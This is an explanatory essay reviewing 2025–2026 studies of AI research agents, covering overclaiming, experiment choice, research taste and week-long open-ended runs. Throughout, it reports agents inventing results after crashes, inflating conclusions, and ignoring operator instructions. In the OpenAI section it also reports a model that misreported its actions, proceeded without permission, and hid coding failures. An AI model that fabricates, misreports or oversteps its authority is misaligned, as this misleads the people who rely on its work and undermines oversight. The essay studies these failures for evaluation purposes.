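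The quota was meant to keep the judge from stopping at the most obvious problem, and the judge had to support each point with something specific, such as a line in a log. But the quota means that even a nearly sound paper gets at least three complaints about its writing, and exaggeration is one of only four writing patterns on the list. The experts' agreement with the judge doesn't remove this worry, because they followed the same rubric.

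A paper counts toward the 78.1% whether it exaggerated one secondary result or built its whole abstract on a false claim. The figure therefore shows that agents usually exaggerate something, but it doesn't measure how serious the exaggeration is. The quota also makes the models look more alike than they are, since the judge had to fill it for both strong and weak models. Even so, the judge recorded about 14 patterns per run for Opus 4.8 and 18 for Qwen 3.7 Max. The large differences, such as the one in invented results, appeared despite the quota and are more reliable than the similarities.

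### Is the fault in the models?

Fei and colleagues trace nearly all of these failures to one missing ability, which they call the metacognitive loop. An agent with this ability would check its claims against its results, revise the ones that do not hold up, and ask whether its method was sound. They argue that the deficit comes from the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns recur across all eight pairs.

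The experiment can't support that argument, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six of the eight ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. The three scaffolds may share a weakness, such as letting an agent submit a paper that it condemned in its own review. To separate the two explanations, the same model would have to run in at least two scaffolds that treat the final review differently. On CORE-Bench, changing only the scaffold made a large difference to Opus 4.5's score.

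All eight models also received the same instructions, which may explain part of the most common failure. After writing the paper, the agent had to reread it as a skeptical reviewer, add a review that named the weakest point, and copy that review into a results file. The instructions did not require it to revise the paper, so an agent that recorded a fatal flaw and stopped had done most of what that last step required. They did call for a hedged conclusion where the evidence was weak, however, so they do not fully explain why an agent would keep a bold headline.

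Fei and colleagues also give some reasons to think the problem is not entirely in the models. They write that catching an unsupported claim "requires no ability the agents lack", since the paper and the files that contradict it are in the same folder, and that the agents are just not required to compare them. They suggest, but did not test, a system that refuses a paper until the agent changes either the result or the claim. If that worked, the problem would be partly in the scaffold. They also acknowledge that the time and token limits may have contributed to some failures.

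Repeating the tasks with the same models, but requiring them to resolve every flaw from their review before submitting, could settle much of this. If most abstracts then became accurate, the 82.5% would mainly reflect a missing instruction. If the agents made small changes to the wording and kept the headline claim, the case for a deficit in the models would be much stronger. For now, the study supports only the claim that current models do not reliably correct their papers unless something makes them.

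### OpenAI's tests from one release to the next

Developers can measure change over time more easily than outside researchers because they can run the same honesty tests on each new model. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on avoiding deception of users, which includes a coding test and a test in which the search tool is deliberately broken. Because the testers know what the tool did, they can tell that a report is false if the tool returned nothing and the model describes search results. They don't have to judge the quality of the research.

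These tests have not shown steady progress. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but then dropped it, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

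GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a model can get better at the work and less truthful about it in a single release. Because this compares two successive models from one company, it is better evidence of a change than any comparison between MLR-Bench and AutoResearchEval. However, the results come from OpenAI's own tests, which cover ordinary use as well as research.

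OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the new model twice as likely to hide coding failures. This is weak evidence, because Owen doesn't say which model OpenAI compared it with, and a doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on "blocker deception". In software, a blocker is something that stops the work, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in that situation when it invented its results on MLR-Bench.

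### Why false reports can fade while conclusions stay inflated

Agents often make false reports when something has stopped them. On MLR-Bench, agents typically invented results after a crash or a failed installation, so an agent that can fix such problems has less reason to invent anything. The counts from AutoResearchEval partly fit this explanation. Opus 4.8 had trouble with its commands and files in 4 runs and invented results in 3, while the counts for Qwen 3.7 Max were 29 and 36.

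GPT-5 mini is an exception. It had trouble in 30 runs, about as often as Qwen, but it invented results in only 6. It gave up early in 44 runs, compared with 23 for Qwen. Better debugging reduces how often an agent gets stuck, but what a stuck agent does next also depends on the model. Giving up is still a failure, but it is far better than a made-up table for someone who has to rely on the paper.

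Inflated conclusions need no such trigger, because every finished experiment has to be interpreted. Opus 4.8 exaggerated in more runs than GPT-5 mini did, perhaps because it gave up early far less often and so had more results to interpret. Better engineering can therefore reduce false reports while leaving inflated conclusions just as common, or even increasing them.

The two also differ in how easily a developer can train against them. A program can compare a claim about a test run with the log and penalize the model for a mismatch. No equally simple check shows whether a result supports a conclusion, and checks on the final answer can reward poorly supported conclusions. In one AutoResearchEval run, Opus 4.8 used a simulation to explain why a chemical reaction favors one of two mirror-image products. According to its review, the control case gave exactly zero by construction, which made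 the main comparison partly circular, and individual energies scattered by about 9 kcal/mol, although the effect was only 2 kcal/mol. The paper still called the effect robust. The benchmark gave it full marks because its conclusion matched the published one.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did something similar on a task about the temperatures at which four related compounds break down. It knew the temperatures in advance, fitted its model to them and presented the close match as evidence for a mechanism. The benchmark gave it 0.9 out of 1 for reaching the right conclusion. Fei and colleagues did not use these scores to train anything, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how similar the scores used in their training are. Training on such scores would reward confident conclusions whether or not the experiment supported them.

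The text that models learn from may also lead them to overclaim. Trehan and Chopra cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on open problems and found it overconfident about what existing methods could do. This did not surprise them, because published mathematics rarely explains why a more obvious strategy fails. Papers in other sciences also tend to leave out failed attempts, so models train on many confident conclusions and few accounts of results that turned out to mean nothing.

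## Do newer agents choose better experiments and try more ideas?

Newer models have become much better at choosing experiments on tasks with a score. It is less clear that their ideas are more varied, or that variety matters as much as researchers thought in 2025. The choice of experiments matters because an agent that fixes its bugs, uses its full budget and reports honestly can still achieve little if it runs the wrong ones. Exploring well takes varied ideas, good choices about what to run next, and a willingness to abandon directions that aren't working, and an agent can improve at one of these without the others.

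### Variety of ideas

Many scaffolds organize research as a search. They store candidate solutions, pick one, have the model change it, and score the result. A greedy search always continues from the best solution so far, while broader methods sometimes return to a weaker one in case it leads to a better one. Swapping the search method is therefore an easy way to make an agent explore more without changing the model.

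Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta compared search methods for AI agents in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025). They used 22 of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle competitions and mostly the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. They started from AIDE, which searches greedily, and tried replacing its search with two alternatives. Monte Carlo tree search also visits branches that have had little attention, and evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and combines them. Neither did better than AIDE's greedy search.

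They then rewrote the instructions that the scaffold gives the model when it drafts, repairs or improves a solution, asking for simple ideas first and more complex ones later. While drafting, the model now saw only parallel attempts at the same task, which encouraged it to try something different. With the same greedy search, these changes raised the share of attempts that earned a medal from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding tree search raised it to 47%, a smaller gain.

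Newer models did not always do better. In Meta's version of AIDE, o1-preview earned more medals than o3, which OpenAI released seven months later.

Many of the same researchers went on to measure variety directly. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analyzed 11,000 MLE-bench runs by six models. They looked at the first few ideas in each run, five at most, and noted what kind of model the agent planned to train, such as decision trees or a transformer. They scored variety as the Shannon entropy of these choices:

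H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas that use architecture i. The entropy H is 0 if an agent always proposes the same kind of model, and 3 if it spreads its ideas evenly over eight kinds. Agents with higher entropy tended to earn more medals (correlation 0.57).

The three stronger models, o3 and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, used an average of 3.5 different architectures in their first five ideas. The three weaker ones, Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM, used 2.8. All six date from 2025, so the comparison is between developers and model sizes and can't show whether variety grew from one generation to the next. Variety also depended on the scaffold. When o3 ran in AIDE, just two kinds of model, decision trees and convolutional networks (a type of neural network used mainly for images), made up 70% of its first ideas. In Meta's own greedy scaffold, the four most common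 kinds together made up 68%.

The correlation alone doesn't show that variety helps, because a better model may have more varied ideas and also write better code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore instructed DeepSeek R1 to propose similar ideas. Its medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with tree search.

About half of that loss came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the language model T5 and running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Variety therefore helped partly by making up for poor engineering, and it should help less when agents can get most of their ideas to run.

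### Two versions of FML-bench

The two versions of FML-bench fit this explanation. The benchmark covers basic machine learning problems such as fairness, privacy and learning from few examples. In each problem, the agent starts from an existing research codebase and tries to beat its results.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested The AI Scientist, AIDE and Claude Code on eight problems, with a budget of 100 steps per run. Zou and colleagues measured variety by representing the structure of each version of the code as a list of numbers and averaging the versions' distances from their center. The AI Scientist scored 24.7, AIDE 23.5 and Claude Code 8.75. The AI Scientist running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on four problems, and greater variety was associated with better results on five. Zou and colleagues concluded that exploring broadly was more productive than pursuing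 one direction.

This conclusion has two problems. Claude Code completed only 7% of its steps on average, often because the model decided to stop, so it had few chances to try different things. Its low variety score may mainly reflect a lack of persistence. Zou and colleagues also kept the best of three runs, as judged on the test data, which favors scattered attempts over steady ones. Even in their results, the model with more varied ideas didn't always do better. In The AI Scientist, GPT-5 scored 28.5 for variety and Gemini 2.5 Pro 20.9, but Gemini had more of the best results.

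The second version, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), was better controlled. It ran six scaffolds on 18 problems, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and averaged three runs instead of keeping the best. Across the 324 runs, the earlier measure of variety had a correlation of only 0.09 with the final result, which was not statistically significant. For the number of distinct families of solutions, the correlation was 0.01. The original AI Scientist, which won in 2025, tied for last.

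The top two scaffolds scored almost the same, although they searched in very different ways. AI Scientist-v2, which uses an elaborate tree search, had an average improvement of 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the measure. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if the score goes up, had 0.192. Runs that beat the starting code early tended to finish higher. Runs that moved far from the starting code also tended to finish higher, but only slightly.

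The measured benefit of variety almost disappeared between the two versions. GPT-5.4's better engineering may be one reason, but the problems, scaffolds and scoring also changed. Nobody appears to have measured variety on the same tasks across several generations of one developer's models, which is the comparison needed to answer the question.

Two studies of idea generation without experiments suggest that newer models may not produce more varied ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger, more heavily aligned models produce better individual ideas but add less and less variety. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) plots the quality of models' research ideas against their knowledge cutoff dates. In its static setting, the top scores level off among the most recent models.

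### Choosing the next experiment

The clearest progress is in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured it in *TasteVal* with eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, training language models, modeling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They call the tasks open-ended because they allow many approaches and the best possible score is far out of reach, but the tasks are still checkable because a program scores every submission.

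Their design separates research taste from coding ability. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. One model judge rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and another rejects reports that offer research advice. Each run has one Nvidia H100 GPU for 40 hours of computation, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The Researcher receives its score on validation data after each submission, but its final result comes from hidden test data.

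Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant research, then directed the same coding agent under the same limits. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

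The main result is an efficiency ratio, which Jaffe and Sherburn call the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took. That score is the final score of whichever run ended lower. If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours, and the model passes that score after 20 hours and keeps improving, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes lower after 40 hours, and the expert had passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The lower run always counts as having used its whole budget. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took the geometric mean over the runs and then over the tasks.

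This ratio works poorly when a model is far from the expert's level. Every model that fails to match the expert's first submission gets the same value, and once a model passes the expert's best score, scoring even better does not change the ratio. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units using models they can measure against both references.

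They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are eight of them, with the human baseline:

| Researcher | Efficiency against the best expert | Final score against the best expert | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments canceled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.29 | 58.4 | 0.02 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 22.5 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 37.2 | 0.19 |
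| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 38.2 | 1.50 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.55 |

The experts needed less than three GPU hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Each Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

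The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is probably better than the best expert, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so they may be no better than the best expert. The comparison is fairly hard on the models because it sets their average run against the best of about three people. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its result.

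### Efficiency and final scores

Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and about every three months after that. The confidence interval for the three-month figure is 1.7 to 5 months. The median estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3 months when Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the newest models, moved the date of the break or used different reference points.

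Final scores did not accelerate in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, efficiency rose 19-fold, while the final score only tripled. This gap is possible because improvement slows as a run goes on. If the last small gain takes an expert 20 hours, a model that reaches that point slightly earlier in the process saves many hours without finishing much higher. The three-month doubling is therefore a good guide to how much computation newer models save, but it overstates how much their results improve.

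Older models such as o1 often got one solution working and then only adjusted its settings, much as agents did on RE-Bench in 2024. After the first 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

Separating the roles does not seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8's efficiency was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 with the separate coding agent.

To check whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Fable 5.0, with web search, sort 540 submissions by 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts in a new way, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained something that was not in the literature. The more efficient runs were mostly composed, and the less efficient ones mostly tuned. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than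 1 modified submission in 30.

None of the 540 experiments was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 others from the most efficient runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining known methods may be sensible with 40 GPU hours and a score to raise, so the result is weak evidence about whether models could invent something if a task needed it.

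Newer models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so a lucky result could send its next several experiments in the wrong direction. Toledo and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mistake in 2025. Their agents picked a final solution by its validation score, and picking by the hidden test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points.

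### Judging research proposals

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth starting. TasteVal doesn't test this, because each task comes with its problem already chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it at Anthropic by asking models to choose between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in answer to questions based partly on 93 real ones from Anthropic's fellowship program. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and includes only pairs that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

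This filtering was necessary because, before the discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion and the confidence filter raised agreement to 68%, and the two-point gap raised it to 77%. The 77% figure is an estimate that uses a different researcher's score for each proposal in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

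The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which rank near the top on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models or show a trend. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

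Anthropic has also compared the next steps that Claude proposes in real research sessions with those its own researchers proposed. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that the model's step was judged better in 50% of cases for Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. The 60% is not comparable to the 60% on TASTE, because 50% here means that the model's suggestions are as good as the researchers', while on TASTE a model would get 50% by guessing. The increase is encouraging, but the post is a second-hand summary of a company's own results, and the percentages depend heavily on who judged the steps and which moments in the sessions Anthropic selected.

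### Why the results differ

A model can beat the best experts on TasteVal and be close to guessing on TASTE because the two tests check judgment differently. On TasteVal, the model finds out within hours whether an experiment raises the score. Nobody ran the proposals in TASTE, so the only check is whether other people liked them. If a model saw a flaw that the researchers had missed, its answer would be marked wrong. A low score shows that a model disagrees with experienced researchers, which is probably a bad sign, but it doesn't show how good the model's preferred projects would have been.

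Poor judgments of proposals, like inflated conclusions, are hard to fix through training. In a forum post about *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that gains on one such benchmark would carry over to others, since models would probably already be much stronger if they did.

In an experiment that falls between the two tests, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the validation data and the scoring method on four of their tasks and told the model only that a hidden score existed. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

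Both models lost about half their efficiency, so Opus 5.0 depended on the score about as much as Opus 4.5 did. Opus 5.0 was still about nine times as efficient, which suggests that its better choices did not come only from optimizing for a visible score. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and those results often predicted the real score poorly.

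The lack of a score may not be the whole explanation. On TasteVal a model can learn from about two dozen experiments, whereas on TASTE it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight separately by asking models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. As on TASTE, the models had to judge in advance, but these predictions had a right answer.

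Models have improved only slowly at predicting an experiment's score before it runs. The best have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that random variation in training would allow. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. The newer models' advantage on TasteVal may therefore come more from responding well to results as they arrive than from knowing beforehand which ideas will work.

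### Leaving a failing direction

Few researchers have tested several generations of models on whether they abandon an approach that isn't working. The share of proposed experiments canceled on TasteVal is a rough measure, since a researcher can also let an experiment finish and then drop the idea. The best experts canceled about 11%, Opus 5.5 canceled 7%, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra canceled less than 1%. The rates didn't consistently rise or fall with newer models. Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment and usually canceled only when it found a bug. The experts tended to change one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see which idea has failed.

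Some of this seems to be habit rather than inability. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a scaffold that did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle while an experiment ran until it had written 200,000 tokens. The model then often wrote down the result it expected and the conditions under which it would stop. It canceled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.25. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53%.

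A scaffold can also decide for the model when to branch out. In the 2026 version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues built an agent that searches greedily until its score stops rising for a set number of steps, then branches out from several of its best earlier solutions. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the other six agents. Greedy search worked well on problems where small changes often helped and badly on those where they rarely did, so switching after a stall gave the agent some of the benefits of both greedy and broader search. The gain is small, and the researchers designed the agent after seeing how the other agents did on the same 18 problems, so it needs a test on new ones.

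The rule works because a flat score is easy to detect. An open research question may not have a score, and agents given a week to work on such a question still often fail to backtrack.

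## What still fails when an agent gets a week and an open research question?

An agent's answer to an open research question is hard to grade, even for people. Conference reviewers are overstretched, and chance plays a large part in their decisions. When NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and report only those accepted.

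*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a way around these problems called a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a finished paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question. The Princeton group behind CORE-Bench led the study.

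### Two questions from unpublished papers

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. David Africa and other researchers at AISI supplied a question about the "personas" of language models, the stable patterns of behavior that affect how a model acts in unfamiliar situations. The agent had to find out whether it could induce, measure and combine such traits by changing a model's weights, and whether the traits changed some behavior that it had not trained the model to show.

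Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied the other question, about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN reads a set of labeled examples together with the new rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training. Its accuracy falls without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design a method that detects drops in accuracy without using the correct labels for the new rows, and that ignores harmless changes in the data. The method also had to depend on something specific to this kind of model.

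The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different developers. It had its own Linux machine, full web access, GPU credits and $3,000 for model calls, and it could check its remaining money and time at any point. It could also give jobs to subagents, which are copies of the model with a fresh memory. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agent was also instructed to send its drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

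Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They patched a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a rewrite because the first drafts were nearly unreadable. They also added a day to the five-day deadline, because both agents had submitted papers that their own referee rated "weak reject" and had listed what they would do with more time.

The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
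|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn a weak accept or better, so the rejections probably surprised few of them. Their predictions were less accurate about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault without help.

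### How the projects shrank

Africa and Nguyen were impressed by both agents' literature reviews and said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that signals from inside the model, such as its gradients, offer no advantage over methods that ignore the model's internals, and spent the rest of the run defending that negative result. Nguyen had worked with similar signals and agreed that the ones the agent tried do not work. But Nguyen objected to the agent concluding from a few failed signals that no useful ones exist, calling this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

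The paper also proposed an alarm that needs only the model's predictions. Nguyen thought it either copied one published method or used part of another. The alarm scored 0.76 when the agent had altered the tables artificially, but only 0.60 when the changes were real. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The Personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave a mildly positive result, and ignored the other two. It also aimed to show that traits carry over to behavior it had not trained for, but dropped that goal after one early test found no effect. A later experiment gave a rival method the same training budget and overturned the paper's main claim.

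The agent had also chosen weak materials. It picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. Africa pointed out that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will naturally use more cheerful words. Africa did find it notable that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

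Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents in both runs began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or synthetic dataset, dropped it when the test showed nothing, and moved on to something more modest. Both agents had given up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. Africa, who followed the Personas run, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

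When a small test finds nothing, the idea may be wrong or the test may have been too weak to detect the effect. For example, if a quick test detects a real effect 30% of the time, an agent that runs it once on each of three sound ideas will discard all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). Nobody knows whether the agents' discarded ideas would have worked, but the tests were too weak to rule them out.

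### Feedback without a change of direction

The agents' own referee raised many of the points that the human graders made later, and it never accepted a draft in at least fifteen rounds of review. It objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which was also Nguyen's main criticism. For the Personas paper, it asked how a fixed list of words could tell whether a text was verbose or just about a different topic.

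The agents responded to such criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The referee mixed the serious problems in with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added so many caveats that the referee complained about a 40-line block of arguments with hypothetical reviewers in the Personas paper. Africa called the finished paper "dense and heavily hedged".

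The agents also handled conflicting reviews poorly. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the referee and the other tools were much more negative. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

The AI referee's record doesn't show that it was a good judge, because both papers were bad and a referee that rejects everything would have done just as well. It was also too mild, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues think a better-calibrated referee might have pushed the agents to change course.

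Neither agent abandoned its project and started again, though they did backtrack in small ways by rerunning experiments and adding checks. On RE-Bench in 2024, agents did best when evaluators restarted them from scratch every half hour. The 2026 agents had more than four days and could have restarted by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents for this.

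The design may have contributed, because each agent had to deliver a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. That could explain why the agents wrote up negative results at the end, but not why they gave up on their first ideas so early.

### Money, time and forgotten rules

Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 out of $3,000 each. Their instructions encouraged them to use what remained, and the logs show that they checked their budgets often. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again.

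Kirgis and colleagues suspect the agents misjudge what they can do in an hour. Language models learn about time from human writing, but an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

The extra day happened to test whether the agents had stopped too soon. The Personas agent used it for a nine-hour experiment on a new method, which failed decisively. The TabPFN agent submitted another draft two hours before the new deadline and got another "weak reject". GPT-5 had also gained nothing from 12 more hours on ResearchGym. In both cases the agent had stopped early, but more time did not help because it had no better direction to take.

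The agents also lost track of their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, because agents in pilot runs had committed too quickly. The agents acknowledged these rules early in the run and later ignored them. Only one agent used its paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The Personas paper had no data figures in its main text, while the AISI researchers' own paper had 15.

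Kirgis and colleagues blame scaffolds, which shorten the record of a long run to fit the model's memory and can drop instructions from the first day. This is plausible, but the agents could have reread the rules in their project files at any time.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and money. They also added a loop. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the PDF, and the loop sent the agent back to work with the review.

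The result was similar. The experiments were again too small, the paper contributed nothing new, and some figures were badly formatted. The agent did better with data, finding and using a dataset with real changes over time or between places instead of relying almost entirely on artificial ones. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding honestly.

It managed its budget just as badly, but by spending too fast. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, and by the time it scaled up a promising one it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Because the loop restarted the agent until a budget ran out, it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped early on its own. Forcing the agent to continue, with a fresh review each time, was not enough to produce a good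 paper.

With its reasoning turned off in the two pilot runs, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and produced inscrutable papers within a few days. With reasoning set to "extra high", the agents read and wrote better but still committed themselves too early. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done with their experiments.

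### Two questions and two graders

Kirgis and colleagues report that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including the pilots and the repeat, so they are unlikely to be a fluke. But those runs cover only two questions, both of which called for a new method. Agents might do better on incremental work.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa noted in an aside that the agent's paper missed the point of the AISI team's paper, a comment a blind reviewer could not have made. Africa and Nguyen are also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews and the material from the Personas run for others to judge. They held back the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because Nguyen's paper was not yet public.

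Bias probably didn't change the verdicts. Both papers broke the page limit, and a referee that saw only the PDF also rejected them. A friendlier grader might have given a 3 but probably would not have accepted either paper.

A more serious gap is that the study has no human comparison. The original authors worked on their papers for months, and nobody gave a skilled researcher six days and the same budget. That researcher might also have failed to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, so the low scores alone cannot show that agents are worse than people at this kind of work. The logs are better evidence, since good researchers with four days left do not usually settle for a result that their reviewers keep rejecting.

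The scaffold may also have contributed to the failures. The bug in OpenClaw kept crashing sessions that used Anthropic's models, and the agent lost some of its memory at each restart. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues think it mattered little, because the two runs failed in the same ways. The Codex repeat supports that view, but it changed both the model and the scaffold. None of the runs tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had made a large difference to Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench.

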